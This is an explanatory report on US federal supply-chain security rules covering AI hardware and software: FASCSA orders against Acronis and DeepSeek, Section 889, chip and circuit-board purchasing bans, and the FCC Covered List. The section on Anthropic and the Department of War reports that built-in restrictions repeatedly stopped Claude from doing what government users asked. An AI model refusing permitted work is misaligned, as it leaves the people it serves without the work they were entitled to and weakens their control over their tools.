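The agenda for NIST's January 2026 workshop on secure hardware includes one talk on provenance and traceability for AI and another on hardware security "for an AI World" (NIST, 2026). The speakers for these talks came from Cadence and Synopsys, which sell chip-design software and could profit from a requirement for more verification. The program also included people from government and the University of Cambridge.

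Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, report that participants wanted evidence-based trust models that work together. For example, an AI server's accelerator designer, memory maker and server maker could each supply good evidence about their own parts. But if they described it in different terms and assumed different attackers, the buyer would struggle to combine it into a judgment about the whole machine.

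Participants also wanted makers to build security and provenance into chips from the start. According to NIST, this could mean giving each chip a cryptographic identity and controlling who has access to it at each stage of its life. A buyer could then check the chip itself instead of relying on a paper trail. The proposals call for continuous assurance from design to the end of a chip's life. For a training cluster, that would mean checking the machines again after firmware updates and repairs.

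These are recommendations from a workshop, so no supplier has to follow them. NIST is also working on traceability. The agenda in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, a May presentation by Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), includes two workshops on provenance and tracing chips from design to application. Tracing an AI accelerator that way could be difficult. Its makers might refuse to share proprietary data, as some manufacturers have with federal agencies. If a package contained chiplets (small dies made to work together) from more than one vendor, there might be no single company that knew its whole history. Someone would also have to pay for keeping the records.

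Besides purchasing requirements, participants in the January workshop suggested pilot programs and government-industry partnerships to overcome the cost. The largest AI developers may be best placed to try such a pilot, since they could offer to pay for tracing one product from design to installation. That would give NIST a real case on which to base a standard for AI hardware.

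## How the Federal Acquisition Security Council excludes suppliers

An agency that follows NIST's guidance decides for itself whether a supplier is too risky. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, other officials can make that decision for the agency, on the advice of the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Several agencies told GAO they were waiting for guidance from this interagency group.

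Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) traces the Act to a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to stop using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then created the council to give the government one central process for judging suppliers, instead of improvising each time.

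A senior official from the White House budget office leads the council, according to Executive Gov. The other members come from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Justice, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. A task force of technical experts helps them assess risks. Some members' departments run laboratories, but the council doesn't.

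### From a referral to an order

Suppose technicians at the weather agency notice that their new network cards are sending data to an unknown address. The agency, or a company or researcher outside the government, can refer the maker to the council. The council then reviews public and non-public information (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). That could include corporate records, published security research and intelligence reports. The council could also ask a member department to take the cards apart, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test a product first.

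If the council's members think the risk is too great, they can recommend an exclusion order, a removal order, or both. An exclusion order bars agencies from buying the company's products, and a removal order requires them to take those products out of existing systems. The council notifies the company, which has 30 days to object. The council has to disclose its reasons only as far as national security and law enforcement allow, so the company may have to answer evidence it can't see.

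The council recommends an exclusion order but can't issue one. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense (now the Secretary of War) for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each can accept or reject the recommendation, so one part of the government may ban a product that another still uses.

A company challenging an order has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges review whether the official followed the law and had enough support for the decision, but they don't order tests of their own.

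The council's orders have little direct effect on private buyers. Under its 2020 rule, an order doesn't stop a private organization from buying a product or make it remove one, unless the order applies to it as a federal contractor or subcontractor. An AI developer with no federal work could therefore use excluded equipment throughout its data center.

In October 2023, DoD, GSA and NASA's interim rule, *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders*, brought the council's orders into federal contracts. Contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months, according to Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. If a new order could affect a contractor's supply chain, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied the banned products or used them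 in its federal work. If it has, it must tell the government within three business days and send more details within another ten.

The contract clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has, and doesn't require an audit. A server maker could therefore comply by searching its purchase records, without inspecting any servers. If a supplier had hidden where a part came from, the search would not reveal it.

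### The DeepSeek order

On October 20, 2026, DHS announced that it had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to remove any they already had. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued the order (number 2026-01, release date July 24) after reviewing the council's recommendation. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes the order and the notice it is attached to, Federal Register document 2026-21447.

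The order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and all their products, as well as products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models. An American firm that sold agencies a document-search tool based on one of those models would have to replace the model or lose the agencies as customers. The order doesn't apply to national security systems or to systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

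Mullin was mainly concerned about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad powers to access private companies' systems. People who open an account on a DeepSeek-hosted service give it personal information, and the service may also track them by the characteristics of their devices. If federal employees entered sensitive material into the service, Chinese officials could learn something useful about Americans or government programs.

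These are good reasons to keep federal employees off DeepSeek's website and app, but weaker reasons to ban the models themselves. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so an agency could run a model on its own isolated server without an account and without sending prompts to China. Mullin's concern that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" would still apply.

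The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee, and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps. Researchers had reported critical vulnerabilities in the app, so technical testing played some part in the decision. But a flaw in an iPhone app is weak evidence about a model running on a government server, and the published order doesn't cite a test that found malware in a model. Mullin also relied on evidence gathered by the council that DHS didn't publish, so officials may know more than they have disclosed.

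Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that some of the privacy concerns about DeepSeek could apply equally to other Chinese models and to American ones. DeepSeek differs from American companies mostly in the government it answers to. That can be a sensible basis for a ban when agencies have plenty of alternatives and nobody can reliably show that a model contains no backdoor. China's foreign ministry objected that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security.

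An agency that needs a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception. It must explain, for example, how losing the product would affect a critical function, and describe other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, approves or rejects each request in writing. Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to apply. If the order is dated July 24, the period ended on September 22, four weeks before the public notice appeared.

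The order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and flag unusual activity until they have removed DeepSeek's products. This monitoring could produce technical evidence about the products, but only after Mullin had banned them.

### The Acronis orders

Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, was the first company to face an order under the Act. In July 2025, more than six years after Congress passed the Act, the Director of National Intelligence excluded the company from purchases by the intelligence agencies. The order, which has no end date, also required the removal of Acronis products from those agencies' systems and from systems that handle sensitive compartmented information.

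The public learned almost nothing about the reasons for the order. According to the SAM.gov listing, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, the government had explained them in a notice to Acronis. That notice isn't public, so outsiders could see that intelligence officials distrusted the company but not whether they had found something in its software.

DHS gave more of an explanation when it extended the ban to civilian agencies in 2026. Acronis' tools have privileged or root access to the computers they protect, and so have extensive control over them, according to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026). However, any company's backup software needs deep access, because it has to read files to copy them. Root access indicates how much damage a malicious update could do, but it isn't evidence that Acronis had sent one or was likely to.

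Acronis seems to have been singled out because of its history in Russia. The Russian technology outlet CNews (*Бегство из России не помогло*, 2026) notes that Acronis left the country in early 2022 and later came under Swedish ownership, but was still banned. Sources told DiMolfetta (*US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny*, 2026) that federal officials had been examining the company across several administrations. The officials may have gathered strong evidence in that time, including technical evidence, but none of the published reasons depends on a laboratory test.

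| | Acronis, intelligence agencies | DeepSeek, civilian agencies | Acronis, civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect or issued | July 11, 2025 | July 24, 2026 | July 31, 2026 |
| Public notice | September 15, 2025 | October 20, 2026 | October 30, 2026 |
| Time to remove products | Not in the public listing | Immediate, unless the agency seeks an exception | 180 days |
| Main public reasons | None | Data stored in China, flaws in an iPhone app, possible malware | Deep access to customers' systems, ties to Russia |

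The dates in the first column come from Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*. The DHS order gives civilian agencies until late January 2027 to remove Acronis' products. The order also covers products that agencies got through resellers and systems that contractors run for agencies.

DHS banned Acronis software from civilian systems a year after the intelligence agencies banned it from theirs, even though the General Services Administration had already removed it from its online store in September 2025. The software was no safer during that year, and a civilian agency that took the lack of a DHS order as reassurance would have been relying on a product that American intelligence officials had already banned from their own systems.

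### An agency head's own power

The 2018 Act also lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier without waiting for the council. This power, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers only that agency's own purchases. The agency can refuse to give the supplier contracts and can bar its other contractors from using that supplier for the agency's work.

The agency head must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce supply chain risk, and that no milder step is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but in an urgent case the agency head can act first and hear from the supplier afterward. The supplier can challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, which also hears challenges to the council's orders.

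The Act defines "supply chain risk" as the danger that someone could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered product at any stage of its life, from design and manufacture through installation, operation and maintenance to retirement. The definition covers only acts done "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information it stores or transmits.

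A hardware Trojan, malicious firmware, or an implant in an AI accelerator would easily fit this definition. It is less clear whether it covers a supplier that openly limits what its product will do.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the Department of War was using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, under contracts that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted to remove those restrictions, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the formal notice followed on March 4. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems, and prohibited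 other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, section 4713 and an older military purchasing statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts. It challenged the use of section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit and the rest of the government's actions in a federal district court in California. In both cases it argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

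The courts disagreed from the start. In March, the California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the government's actions while the lawsuit went on (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713. According to MeriTalk, in the meantime Anthropic couldn't get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

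In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. She described the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed over whether the contracts allowed Claude to be used in a military operation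 then under way overseas. The department could no longer be sure that the model would work as it needed.

Anthropic argued that the definition requires ill intent because Congress wrote it with hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas disagreed. He read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something, either of which can be done with good motives. On this reading, what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

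The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had promptly explained the exclusion and given the company a fair chance to contest it. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not to punish the company for speaking in support of AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the same methods of interpretation and the Act's legislative history to conclude that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable would count as a supply chain risk.

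The definition supports arguments both for and against requiring malice for every listed act. The word "maliciously" appears only before "introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress required malice for that act alone. But the list begins with sabotage, and most people would expect the acts that follow to be malicious too.

Burke Kappler of CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, sides with Henderson, arguing that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure ordinary suppliers over their contract terms. CCIA has a stake in the question, since it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic and its members sell to the government under their own contract terms. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may be more careful about publicly airing disputes with the department.

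The government's defenders say the military must control the tools it depends on. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the armed forces need full access to Anthropic's models if they are going to use them in sensitive systems. A commander who learns during an operation that a model won't carry out a task has a serious problem, even if its maker meant well. That is a strong reason to buy a different model, but it doesn't settle whether Congress meant the law on supply chain risk to cover the problem.

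Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November.

The evidence that satisfied the majority included Anthropic's own descriptions of its product, several refused requests, and a disagreement about a contract. None of it concerned a secret function or a compromised component. Both sides agreed that Anthropic had imposed the restrictions. A foreign government that saw only the designation could easily have assumed that American officials had found a backdoor.

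The majority's reading could also cover hardware that works exactly as its maker describes. Suppose a chip designer kept the ability to switch off its accelerators remotely if a customer broke the terms of sale, and told every buyer so. An agency head could probably call that a supply chain risk on this reading, because the designer could deny the use of the product. Under Henderson's reading, the designer's openness about the switch would count heavily against calling it a supply chain risk.

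### What an order proves

An order from the council's process shows that the council recommended it and that a senior official thought the source too risky for certain federal systems. A decision under section 4713 shows only that one agency head thought so. Neither requires proof that anyone has tampered with a product, so a banned product may be free of tampering. This standard is reasonable for a buyer trying to prevent harm, since an agency that waited for proof of a backdoor might already have lost its data.

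A court's approval adds little technical assurance. The D.C. Circuit said it owed the department more deference because the case involved national security judgments. Even a court that reviewed the decision more closely, as Lin did, would examine the government's reasons rather than the product.

An order could still help a developer choosing AI hardware. If the council excluded a maker of management controllers because intelligence officials knew it worked for a hostile state, the developer would be wise to avoid that maker, even without seeing the evidence. Laboratory tests of a sample controller could not warn the developer that the company's next firmware update might be malicious. The Act covers hardware as well as software, although the Acronis and DeepSeek orders mainly concerned software and online services.

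The absence of an order is much weaker evidence about a supplier than an order is. No supplier faced an order from this process between the Act's passage in December 2018 and July 2025, but that doesn't mean every supplier was safe in those years. The council reviews particular companies, often after a referral, rather than the whole market. It keeps no list of suppliers it has examined and found trustworthy.

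Officials may also take no action against a supplier they have doubts about. National security officials have also worried about Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which make the Kimi and Qwen models, according to Johnson, but the DeepSeek order doesn't name them. Diplomatic concerns can also delay action. In June 2026, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) relayed a report that the government was holding back a separate blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though officials considered the firms on it national security risks. In other cases, Congress has already acted against a supplier directly, as it did with Huawei in Section 889.

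Even a complete list of untrustworthy suppliers wouldn't show whether someone had intercepted the hardware, and the published list isn't always up to date. A developer who searched the Federal Register on October 1, 2026, would not have found either of the two orders DHS had issued in July.

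## Section 889 and other purchasing bans based on who made a part

Congress had already banned equipment from five Chinese companies when it created the Federal Acquisition Security Council in December 2018. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 names the companies, so an agency can refuse a Huawei router without waiting for a referral, a review or an order. Newer laws place similar bans on chips and circuit boards, which are harder to trace because buyers seldom know who made the ones inside a product.

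### The two bans in Section 889

Agencies apply Section 889 through a standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021). It covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For Hikvision and Dahua, which make security cameras, and Hytera, which makes two-way radios, it covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment used for national security purposes, such as guarding government buildings. The same rules apply to the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. The FCC separately restricts equipment from all five companies. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies, without first finding a fault in their products, based on a reasonable belief that the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to them.

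The clause doesn't define "telecommunications equipment." A router clearly qualifies, and a network card probably does. It is much less clear whether the term covers an AI accelerator, which Huawei also makes.

Part A of Section 889, in force since August 2019, stops agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on covered equipment. Part B, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with a company that relies on covered equipment in its own business, even if the company never uses it for federal work.

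Part B can therefore affect a private AI data center. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to the weather agency and trains its models in a separate building, where ZTE switches connect the servers. The agency can't sign or renew a contract with the developer, even though no government data passes through those switches. Renting the building from a company that owns the switches probably wouldn't help, because the developer would then be using a service that uses covered equipment. A developer with no federal contracts can ignore both Section 889 and the council's orders.

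The clause requires main contractors to include Part A in their subcontracts but leave out Part B. The company that supplies the developer's network cables could therefore use Huawei equipment in its own offices.

Both bans apply when the covered equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, which the clause defines as any component the system needs to function or perform properly. Size and price don't matter, so a cheap network card is essential if the server can't communicate without it. The bans also apply to "critical technology", which consists largely of weapons and goods under export controls.

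Section 889 has two exceptions. A contractor can provide a service that connects to someone else's network, such as roaming on a foreign phone network that contains Huawei equipment. It can also provide telecommunications equipment that can't redirect users' data or reveal what they are sending. Both exceptions suggest that Congress was mainly worried about spying on traffic, which is a different problem from a Trojan in an accelerator that corrupts a model during training.

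### How a contractor complies

A company that wants federal work first checks SAM.gov for suppliers the government has excluded over covered equipment. It then ticks "does" or "does not" on a form, *Covered Telecommunications Equipment or Services* (2020). A rule in the Federal Register (2020) lets companies answer the question about their own use of covered equipment once a year. A company that answered "does not" can skip the more detailed version of that question when bidding for a contract.

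Before answering, the company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into who made the equipment it uses. As under the council's orders, this covers only information the company already has and, in the clause's words, "excludes the need to include an internal or third-party audit," so the company doesn't have to question the maker of its servers.

Officials don't have to check a company's answer either. Under a similar Pentagon ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment, contracting officers may accept a "does not" answer unless they have an independent reason to question it, according to the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*. A company that knowingly lied could face a fraud suit, so it has good reason to be honest about what it knows but little reason to find out more.

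A contractor that discovers covered equipment during a contract, or hears about it from a subcontractor or anyone else, must report it within one business day. The report must identify the contract, the supplier, the brand and the model, and include any readily available information about how to reduce the risk. Within another ten business days, the contractor must explain what it did to keep the equipment out and what it will do differently.

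The clause is numbered 52.204-25 in the version of the purchasing rules that took effect in March 2026. Officials are rewriting those rules and collecting the supply-chain bans in a new Part 40, so newer contracts may number the clause differently. By July 2026 the rewrite had moved from temporary changes at individual agencies to formal rulemaking, according to Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026).

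### A relabeled network card

Suppose a small company analyzes storm data for the weather agency on a server in its own office. A distributor bought the server's network card from Huawei, covered Huawei's name with its own label and sold the card to the server maker. The card carries all the server's traffic, so it is an essential component and doesn't qualify for either exception.

The analytics company searches its invoices for the five names, but the invoices list only the server maker. Its staff have never heard of the distributor. The company ticks "does not", which is false, even though it has done everything the clause requires.

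The same search would succeed if the company had better records. The server maker might have sent a parts list that named Huawei, or a technician might have mentioned the card in an email. The company's software might have recorded the card's network address. The first half of the address normally identifies the manufacturer that registered it, so searching the inventory for Huawei's addresses would reveal the card, unless a careful counterfeiter had changed the address as well as the label.

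Six months later the card fails, and a technician finds Huawei's name under the label. The company has one business day to tell the agency. It might have to replace the card before the agency can renew the contract, unless the agency gets a waiver.

If the company had sold the server to the agency, Part A would apply. The clause defines a reasonable inquiry only for equipment that a company uses, so a seller can't safely assume that a quick search of its files is enough. However, the clause doesn't require sellers to have their products examined.

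The technician learned only who made the card, and the card may never have caused any harm. If it had been an American card with an implant, the company could have truthfully ticked "does not".

It is also hard to measure how well the ban works. Nearly every contractor might tick "does not" either because they removed their Huawei equipment or because they never found it. Telling the difference would require inspecting a sample of contractors' equipment.

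### Chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC

From December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 bans agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips designed, produced or provided by three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their affiliates and any company that the government finds to be connected to the government of a "country of concern", according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. The ban is based on a chip's connection to particular manufacturers (Mayer Brown, 2026).

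In February 2026, the agencies that write the purchasing rules published a proposal for carrying out the law, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), in the Federal Register. The proposal covers commercial products and even very small purchases, which many purchasing rules exempt. For critical systems, the ban would also cover products that use another device containing a banned chip. For example, an agency couldn't buy a drone's control station for such a system if the drone contained a banned chip, even if the station itself didn't.

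Section 5949 is narrower than Section 889 in one respect, though. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* notes that it has no blanket ban on contractors' own use of the chips. An AI developer could sell an agency a product without the chips and still train its models on servers whose storage drives contain YMTC memory.

Tracing a chip is harder than tracing a router. SMIC makes chips that other companies design, and those chips usually carry the designer's name. A power-control chip on a server board might carry an American brand even though a Chinese foundry made it. The designer might also use two foundries for the same chip and sell both versions under one part number.

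Under the proposal, a contractor must therefore look beyond its own files. Before bidding, it must identify the electronic products it is offering and look for the source of their chips. It can consult manufacturers' websites, a government list of banned companies, or commercial tools that map supply chains. If it still can't confirm that a product is free of the banned chips, it must ask its suppliers, who make their own inquiries and certify the result.

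The weather agency would get a certification for its 200 servers from the vendor, the vendor would ask the server maker, and the server maker would ask the companies that made the boards. Someone would have to ask the designer of each power-control chip which foundry it used. The designer knows the answer, but everyone further up the supply chain relies on a series of written statements.

The Department of Commerce may also publish a list of organizations that have certified their products as free of banned chips. Contractors could rely on the list unless they found a discrepancy or had reason to doubt a certification. This would save hundreds of companies from asking the same chip designer the same question, but one false or careless certification could mislead all of them.

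A contractor that finds or suspects a banned chip after winning a contract would have 72 hours to report it, even if an exception allows the chip. The law permits 60 days, but the agencies chose a shorter deadline to give the government more time to limit any damage. The contractor can't be sued for reporting a chip in a product that another company made. If it made or assembled the product itself, it gets the same protection only if it makes a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the banned chips. These protections should make contractors less afraid of finding banned chips.

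The proposal would also require certain companies in the chip business to tell customers outside the government when their products contain a banned chip. This could give AI developers useful information about the servers they buy. But the proposal doesn't specify what the notice must contain or how to deliver it, so a company could post it on a web page that few customers read.

The main argument for the ban is that production offers many chances to add a backdoor, and that the risk is much harder to find and reduce once a chip is inside a product. Like the council's orders, the ban doesn't require anyone to have found a backdoor, and it doesn't protect against a Trojan inserted by an employee at an American, Korean or Taiwanese company.

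Some commenters on an earlier draft thought the plan was impractical because a banned part can enter a product at almost any stage of manufacturing. The agencies made some allowances. Agencies don't have to remove equipment they buy before the ban starts and can keep buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until December 2028. The head of an agency can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time, after consulting other officials about the availability of substitutes and the risk to national security.

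The government estimates that the rule will cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year and about $150 million in each later year. The public, mainly contractors and their suppliers, would pay all but about $60 million. Wiley warns that some companies may have to redesign their products to replace the banned chips.

The Pentagon also bans purchases based on its much longer list of Chinese military companies. Under Section 805 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, it stopped contracting directly with those companies on June 30, 2026, with some exceptions. From June 30, 2027, it also can't buy goods that include their products, according to DLA Piper (2026). All three chipmakers in Section 5949 are on the list, so the Pentagon will probably have to avoid their chips six months before other agencies do.

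The list can change quickly. In February 2026 the Pentagon briefly posted a version that removed several semiconductor companies, but the version it published in June included CXMT and YMTC.

### Circuit boards from four countries

The ban on circuit boards starts sooner, on January 1, 2027. It bars the Department of War from acquiring certain boards from companies located in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2026 the department published an advance notice, the step before a proposed rule, on how it plans to carry out the ban.

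The ban applies to boards that help route, connect, transmit or secure data in devices that commonly connect to a network, which includes the main board of nearly any server. But according to Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026), the ban would reach boards in commercial products only if the products went into weapons, command systems or other systems that the Pentagon considers sensitive. Redstone GCI's *DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026) gives the example of a computer monitor with a Chinese board. The Pentagon could probably buy the monitor for an ordinary office but not for a major weapon.

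The department plans to focus on the "geographic point of fabrication", according to a passage of the notice quoted in Read's *U.S. Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems Seeks Public Comment on PCBs*. This is where a factory made the bare board, before anyone attached the chips. Section 889, by contrast, applies to a company wherever it operates. TTM, an American board maker, has factories in both China and the United States, and the ban would treat its Chinese boards differently from its American ones.

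The treatment of a board from a Chinese-owned factory in Thailand is less clear. The law covers companies under Chinese control, but a rule based only on the factory's location would allow the board. A bare board made in Ohio could also be sent to China for assembly, where a worker could add an implant. The law covers assembled boards as well as bare ones, so the final rule will need to specify how contractors should trace the later steps.

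Contractors would have to pass the requirements down to every level of their supply chains. Before installing a covered board, they would collect certificates and manufacturing records from every supplier and factory involved. The government could ask to see the data, and suppliers couldn't cite trade secrets to refuse or delay. That is a large change from the experience of civilian agencies, in which manufacturers declined to say where their parts came from.

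Contractors that want a waiver to use a board from one of the four countries would face the strictest requirements. Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026) describes four conditions they would have to meet, two of which use standards from IPC, an electronics industry association.

| Condition for a waiver | What it could show | What it could miss |
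|---|---|---|
| Current certificate under O-TTPS, the industry standard for supplier security | The company follows secure practices | A problem in the particular board |
| Detailed manufacturing records under IPC-1782 | Where the materials came from and which machines made the board | A false entry, or a malicious change in the design |
| Independent testing by an assembler certified under IPC-1791, or by a Pentagon laboratory, before installation | Counterfeits, added parts and altered connections | A change too subtle for the tests |
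| Protection of the design files as sensitive government information | Outsiders had little chance to study the design | Copying by the factory, which needs the files |

Unlike Sections 889 and 5949, the testing condition requires someone to examine the hardware. The contractor must submit a plan for checking that the board contains no unauthorized logic, malicious changes or counterfeit parts. The assembler that does the testing must be in the United States or an approved allied country. If it has financial ties to the contractor, a Pentagon laboratory must confirm its results. The contractor and the testing facility would also have to keep the inspection images for at least ten years, so investigators could look at them again if they learned of a new kind of implant.

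The notice requires independent testing mainly for waivers, so a Chinese board with a waiver could come with better technical evidence than an American board without one, which would have certificates and records. A buyer worried about implants from any source would want both boards independently tested.

The condition about design files may be almost impossible to meet. The department says it won't rely on suppliers' assurances because a factory in one of the four countries can't guarantee it will protect sensitive information. But the factory needs the design to make the board. The department has asked companies how a contractor with a waiver could send the files safely, which suggests it doesn't have an answer yet. Redstone expects waivers to take a lot of work and be rare.

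The department estimates that an assembler would need 8 to 16 months to get certified under IPC-1791, and 3 to 11 months for each of the other two standards. An assembler that applied for IPC-1791 certification on the day the notice appeared couldn't expect to get it before March 2027, two months after the ban begins.

Industry groups disagree about whether to delay the requirements. In October 2026, with the final rule still pending, Huxiu's *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026) reported that ITI, which represents technology companies, had asked for another 36 months after the final rule before the requirements apply to commercial products. PCBAA, which represents American board makers, wants no delay. Both groups have money at stake, because ITI's members would have to find and document new suppliers, and PCBAA's members would get some of the orders.

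American board makers would need time to replace many Chinese boards. According to Huxiu, the US share of world board production has fallen from 30 percent to 4 percent, and even TTM needs about four years to bring a new factory to full output. The article stresses how hard Chinese manufacturers are to replace, but it also cites a Citi estimate that the ban would directly affect less than 1 percent of demand for Chinese boards. The Pentagon is a small market, and the ban doesn't generally cover commercial AI servers.

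## The FCC Covered List and equipment authorization

Equipment on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Covered List can't get the authorization that most new electronic devices need before import or sale. The list therefore affects private buyers as much as federal ones, unlike Section 889 and the council's orders.

### How equipment gets on the list

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (Secure Networks Act) requires the FCC to publish the Covered List, which includes services as well as equipment. The FCC doesn't decide what belongs on it. According to the Nebraska Broadband Office's *Federal Communications Commission Covered List*, the list is based exclusively on four sources: Section 889, and determinations by an interagency body with national security expertise, by the Department of Commerce, or by a national security agency such as the Department of War.

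The FCC's rules also allow it to list equipment only if the equipment can redirect or reveal users' data, let someone disrupt a network remotely, or "otherwise" pose an unacceptable risk. The last option is so broad that this requirement probably excludes very little.

The FCC acts quickly once it has a determination. An interagency body convened by the White House issued its findings on foreign-made robots and power inverters on July 27, 2026, and the FCC added both to the Covered List the next day, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The law doesn't require FCC engineers to examine the products, and they couldn't have done so in a day.

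The FCC also can't add to the Covered List without a determination. In comments on its rules, Chris McGuire urged it to list the chipmakers that Section 5949 bans from federal purchases, including SMIC and YMTC. The FCC replied in its July 2026 order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), that it had no authority to add anyone on its own initiative.

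At first, a listing mainly affected federally subsidized telephone and internet companies, which had to remove the equipment from their networks, according to the Federal Register. In the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, Congress told the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the FCC adopted the ban in 2022.

### What the tests measure

The FCC uses equipment authorization mainly to prevent radio interference. All digital electronics give off some radio waves, and a badly designed device can disrupt others nearby. A laboratory measures emissions from a sample of the product at a range of frequencies and compares them with the FCC's limits. If the product has a transmitter, the laboratory also checks the transmitter's power and frequencies. Private laboratories do most of this work. The FCC also has its own laboratory in Maryland, where engineers assess interference risks and check compliance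 with technical rules (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

A product can get authorization in two ways. Certification, the stricter one, is normal for phones, Wi-Fi equipment and other products that transmit radio signals on purpose. The applicant sends its test data to a certification body, a private organization that reviews applications for the FCC. The applicant must also sign a statement that the product isn't covered equipment and disclose whether the applicant itself is on the list.

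The other way is a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier has the product tested, keeps the results and declares that the product complies, without filing anything with the FCC. The FCC created this procedure for personal computers and their accessories. Servers and accelerator cards normally qualify for it too, because they don't transmit radio signals on purpose. The FCC may therefore have no record of the servers in an AI training cluster.

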